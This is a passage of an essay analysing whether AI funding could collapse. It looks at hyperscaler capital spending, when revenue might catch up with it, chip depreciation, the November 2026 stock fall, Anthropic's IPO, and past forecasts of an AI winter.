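A disappointment in general-purpose models would strain AI funding much more than the one in self-driving did. Frontier-model companies received about 27% of private AI investment in 2025. If their funding fell by 85%, as self-driving's did, total investment would fall by 23% even if the rest of AI lost nothing. For the total to halve, funding for the rest of AI would also have to fall by about 37%.

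A disappointment in frontier models could plausibly reduce funding for other AI companies too, because many of them sell products built on those models or supply the computing power to run them. Frontier-model companies raised another $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, so their share of AI funding has probably grown. To keep that money in AI, investors would also have to quickly find another line of work that could absorb a very large amount of it.

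## Can today's spending outlast a delay in general ability?

In the timing version of the argument, a winter comes if funders run out of patience or capital before AI becomes general enough to repay them. How likely this is depends on who the funders are, how much they spend, and how soon revenue from customers could replace their funding.

### Who pays now

Much of the money comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that their capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, and also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from their January forecast of about $640 billion. Some of this pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI presumably accounts for most of the growth.

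In the 1960s a few government agencies paid for nearly all AI research, and an act of Congress could restrict most of them at once. Today's four big spenders have their own profits from advertising, shopping and software. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes part of their spending as defensive, because a cloud company that stops building may lose its customers to one that carries on. This fear keeps each company spending while the others build, but four is still a small number of funders, and if one cut back, the other three would have less to fear from doing the same.

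Shareholders also fund this spending. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

Lenders may be the least patient funders. A shareholder who waits ten years for a breakthrough could become very rich, but a lender gets only the agreed interest and so has little reason to take the same risk. The total debt is hard to measure because it is spread across technology companies, data-centre developers and private funds. Marcus quotes a report from 13 November that banks were "dumping AI loans" while borrowers needed trillions of dollars more. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects AI capital expenditure to total more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and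 asks whether so much borrowing could push up interest rates and bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

Some AI spending is also funded by the companies that receive it. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a company that rents out computing power, and the company spends it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue, but no customer has yet paid anything for AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Those sales are real, but they mostly measure how much other companies are spending on AI rather than how much AI earns.

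### When could revenue catch up?

Let annual spending be k times annual revenue from customers, and suppose that revenue grows at rate r and spending at rate g. After t years, revenue has grown by a factor of (1 + r)ᵗ and spending by (1 + g)ᵗ. They are equal when

t = ln(k) / ln((1 + r)/(1 + g)).

For example, if spending starts at four times revenue (k = 4), and revenue grows by 100% a year (r) while spending grows by 30% (g), revenue catches up after about 3.2 years. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, it takes about 9.7 years. If revenue grows no faster than spending, it never catches up.

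Funders have to cover the difference in the meantime. If spending starts at 100 and revenue at 25, the gap is 75 in the first year, 80 in the second, 69 in the third and 20 in the fourth, which adds up to about 2.4 times the first year's spending. If that first year's spending were $730 billion, funders would have to find nearly $1.8 trillion before revenue caught up, so even a three-year wait could leave them without enough money.

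Published figures for g differ widely. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital expenditure grows 16% a year, from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Morgan Stanley forecasts that eight large companies will spend $1.641 trillion in 2027 and $1.760 trillion in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion*. That is growth of 7%, but from a level that Goldman doesn't expect until 2031. The table keeps k at 4 and shows how many years revenue would need.

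| Growth in spending | Revenue doubles every year | Revenue grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (the four companies, third quarter of 2026) | 16.6 | never |
| 30% (illustration) | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| 16% (Goldman Sachs, 2026 to 2031) | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 7% (Morgan Stanley, 2027 to 2028) | 2.2 | 4.1 |

If spending keeps growing at its current rate, revenue will not catch up before the 2040s, even if it doubles every year. The funders are therefore relying on their spending to slow down soon, as both banks expect.

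The value of k is much harder to find, because large companies mostly combine AI sales with sales of other cloud services or advertising in their reports. If customers pay $180 billion for AI in 2026, the four companies' spending is about four times that, so k is about four. If customers pay $70 billion, k is about ten, and the 3.2 years in the illustration become 5.3.

### Profit margins and the life of a chip

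The formula treats every dollar of revenue as available to pay for data centres, but AI companies also have to pay for electricity and staff. If only half the revenue is left after these costs, k effectively doubles, and the 3.2 years become 4.8.

In another respect the formula is too strict. A data centre lasts for several years, so one year's revenue need not cover the whole purchase. Wang and Chen use a simplified payback condition that takes this into account. In words, annual revenue should be at least

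purchase cost / useful life + running costs + required return on the capital.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre that costs $100 million a year to run, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. If everything in it lasts five years, the company needs $400 million in annual revenue, including $200 million to recover the initial spending. If it lasts only three years, the company needs $533 million, a third more. Capex Watch's *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (2026), an interactive model, gives AI chips an economic life of three to five years, so this range is realistic.

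A long equipment life also makes a company's accounts look better while its spending is growing. Suppose a company spends 25, 50 and 100 in successive years on equipment that lasts five years, and records a fifth of each purchase as a cost each year. In the third year it records a cost of 35, although it spends 100. If it then keeps spending 100 a year, the recorded cost rises to 100 over the next four years. Profits could therefore look worst a few years after spending levels off.

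### The argument about 2030

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that this decade is unusually likely to produce decisive advances. Companies had been increasing the computing power behind their models very quickly, largely by spending more. That can't go on for long, because spending would soon reach the most that companies, and even whole economies, can afford. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued similarly in 2025 that either AI would become capable enough by about 2030 to pay for or speed up its own development, or progress would slow. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power and chip supplies would probably allow training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, if companies were willing to pay.

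If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year from $730 billion, it would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030, or roughly a quarter of the present American economy. That won't happen without an extraordinary rise in revenue. Morgan Stanley forecasts that growth will fall to 7% as early as 2028, so the slowdown may well come before 2030.

The effect on progress is less clear. If chips give twice as much computing per dollar every two years, a hundredfold increase in computing power takes just under five years with spending growing by 84% a year, and about 13 years with flat spending. That is a severe slowdown but not a stall, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. AI that does a large share of the research could also weaken the link between spending and progress.

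The argument also predicts slower growth in spending, which is different from a collapse. A field that spends $1.7 trillion every year for a decade is not in a winter, but businesses built on the assumption that spending would keep doubling could still go bankrupt. If general ability hasn't arrived by the time spending flattens, funders also face a longer wait for it, just as the recorded costs of their earlier purchases rise.

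### Could coding pay for it?

A customer who wants software doesn't need a model that can also run a hospital. If a few fields brought in enough revenue, a delay in general ability wouldn't matter much to funders.

Capex Watch estimates that the industry needs $1.3–1.5 trillion of revenue a year to break even on its planned spending. Suppose the world has 30 million programmers who cost their employers an average of $60,000 a year, or $1.8 trillion in total. If employers spent another quarter of that on AI for coding, AI companies would receive $450 billion a year. That would be one of the largest software markets ever, but only about a third of what the industry needs. If coding were the only source of revenue, companies would probably have to cut their planned spending by more than half, which could count as a funding collapse even though the product worked and sold well.

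Two more fields of the same size would bring the total to $1.35 trillion. In several candidate fields, as in coding, most of the work happens on a computer and engineers can test the result. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), the investor David Cahn reports seeing impressive results over the previous six months in hardware engineering, chip design, circuit boards and battery research. So AI could perhaps earn enough revenue without anything like full general ability if it became good at several large fields.

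However, a company can do valuable work without being paid its full value. If several companies sell equally good models, they will undercut each other and their customers will keep most of the benefit. Marcus argues that this has already happened. Because everyone trains similar models on similar data, he says, nobody has a lasting technical advantage, prices have fallen and profits "remain elusive". General ability wouldn't automatically solve this problem, because companies with equally general models could also have a price war.

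### The share-price fall of November 2026

On 5 November, two days after the American midterm elections, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 4.4%, its biggest one-day fall since April 2025. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the fall with midterm votes to limit data centres.

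The chipmaker AMD lost 17.3% that day and Nvidia 9.3%, whereas Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2% and 4%. This is roughly what one would expect if investors feared that fewer data centres would be built, since a chipmaker loses sales when a data centre is cancelled, while the company that cancels it saves money. The four big spenders also have other businesses, so their smaller losses don't show that investors still trusted their AI plans.

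A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The board had opened an investigation after reports that a foreign-intelligence effort had targeted him, though it said it had no reason to believe any secrets had been compromised. Investors wondered whether Nvidia would keep financing its customers without him. By 20 November its shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, cutting the company's value by about $1.4 trillion. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, a day after President Trump called for his return (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

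Neither the votes nor the resignation had anything to do with how general AI is. A third reported cause, doubt about whether companies can keep spending at this rate, is closer to the timing argument. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, the share who thought companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who thought the opposite by a record 38 percentage points. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, adds that 52% expected at least one of the biggest builders of AI data centres to announce spending cuts within six months, or by about May 2027.

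Three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that selling such a speculative offering during a crash "won't be easy". Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. That price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97 on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows.

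Marcus was therefore too pessimistic about demand, but he was about right on price. He had said that Anthropic would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion, and the offer price implies roughly that. The offering also shows that many investors could lose faith in chipmakers and still put a record sum into a company that builds general-purpose models. But a successful first day reflects only investors' hopes, and Anthropic now has to justify the price.

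### Spending plans after the fall

So far, the fall doesn't seem to have reduced spending plans. In a report dated 8 November, three days after the biggest fall, Morgan Stanley kept its forecast of total spending and warned only that new requirements for data-centre developers could delay some construction until 2029. Later in the month, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for its next quarter, 12% more than in the quarter that had just ended.

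This evidence is weaker than it looks, because customers probably ordered most of those chips before November and the four big companies last announced their spending plans in October. Microsoft did lower its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion that month, but it did so because suppliers had delivered computing capacity late. The companies' next results will be a better test.

Some of the delay might help, because if voters force companies to build more slowly, spending grows more slowly and revenue has a better chance of catching up. That works only if the companies already have enough computing power to serve paying customers, since they can't sell capacity they haven't built.

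Higher interest rates would be more dangerous because they affect everyone who borrows. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) reports that in mid-November traders considered a December rate rise nearly certain. However capable its models are, a company that owes $100 billion pays $5 billion a year in interest at 5% and $7 billion at 7%.

### Marcus and Cahn

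Marcus and Cahn both think that spending on data centres is unsustainable and that too much of the money is circular, but they disagree about what the spending has bought.

Marcus thinks the technology is part of the problem. He argues that language models are still unreliable, that many customers have seen no return on them, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one subsidised quarter at Anthropic. A chipmaker can't keep growing if its customers lose money using its chips. Cahn, by contrast, writes that "the fundamentals behind AI have never been stronger". He says that some companies can switch to the newest model and see all their test results improve, which increases usage.

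Cahn invests in AI startups, so he has an interest in believing this, but that interest also makes his warning about startups more credible. He explains that when money became scarce in 2022, software companies survived by cutting staff, whereas AI startups have few staff to cut and spend nearly all their money on computing.

Suppose a software company has revenue of $10 million a year and spends $2 million on running its service and $12 million on staff. It loses $4 million a year, but it could make a profit of $1 million by cutting its staff costs to $7 million. An AI startup with the same revenue might spend $12 million on computing and $2 million on staff. It also loses $4 million, but would still lose $2 million if it dismissed all its staff. It has to raise its prices, find cheaper computing or ask investors for more money. Cahn thinks many venture funds have already spent their entire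 budgets for 2026, and that their own backers may be reluctant to provide more.

Cahn, the optimist, has therefore given the clearer account of how AI could lose its funding while it is still improving. His account doesn't depend on Marcus's view of language models, and the loss of funding he describes would hurt even companies with good products. But he is describing startups, whereas Amazon and Google can pay for data centres out of their other profits for a long time. Total funding is unlikely to halve unless companies of that size cut back too.

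### Is it a bubble?

Wang and Chen wrote their study in May, before the November fall. They divide an asset's price into a fundamental part, which expected future earnings can justify, and a bubble part, which depends on hopes of reselling the asset for more. If a share costs $150 and its expected earnings justify $100, the other $50 may be a bubble. The analyst may also have underestimated the earnings, which is a serious problem with a technology this new.

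They therefore propose combining five kinds of evidence:

- how much each company really depends on AI
- whether plausible future earnings justify its price
- whether the price is accelerating in a way that feeds on itself
- how much hype there is, and how many new shares companies are selling
- whether revenue can repay the capital expenditure

They apply this to each part of the industry separately and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They worry most about speculative data centres, private companies that build large models, and application companies with thin profits. They consider the leading chip companies better supported, because those companies already have large revenues and high margins.

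The paper mainly proposes a method and reviews other people's evidence, so its conclusion is more of an informed judgement than a test result. Events in November fit that conclusion poorly, since chip shares fell heavily while investors rushed to buy a company that builds large models. But Wang and Chen had warned of the relevant weakness, which is that chipmakers sell to a few customers who may order more than they need during a shortage and then stop.

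They also compare data centres with the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the late 1990s. Many investors lost their money, but the cables were eventually useful. An AI bust would leave less behind. The buildings and power connections would last, but most of the money goes on chips, which may be obsolete before demand recovers.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, estimated a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030. He defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual worldwide investment in AI, which makes his forecast unusually easy to check. If winters arrive at random and there were two between 1956 and 2023, the chance of another within seven years is about 19%, or about 10% if there was only one. Grunewald's estimate was lower mainly because he thought AI now produced useful results, which earlier systems had mostly failed to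 do.

No such fall has happened, and private investment more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. This is only slight evidence that 5% was right. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, someone who said 20% should still have been about 89% confident of getting this far without a winter, compared with about 97% for someone who said 5%.

Some of his reasoning has aged badly. He expected products like ChatGPT to become profitable within a year or two, and Marcus denies that they have. He also thought that a long wait for transformative AI wouldn't necessarily cause a winter, because investors were mostly betting on ordinary products. That was plausible when a large investment meant a few hundred million dollars, but it is less so now that investors value a single company at $1.5 trillion.

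Because of the boom, even if his forecast came true and investment fell by half from its 2025 level, AI would still receive about $172 billion a year, well above the $104 billion that investors put in during the year he made the forecast.
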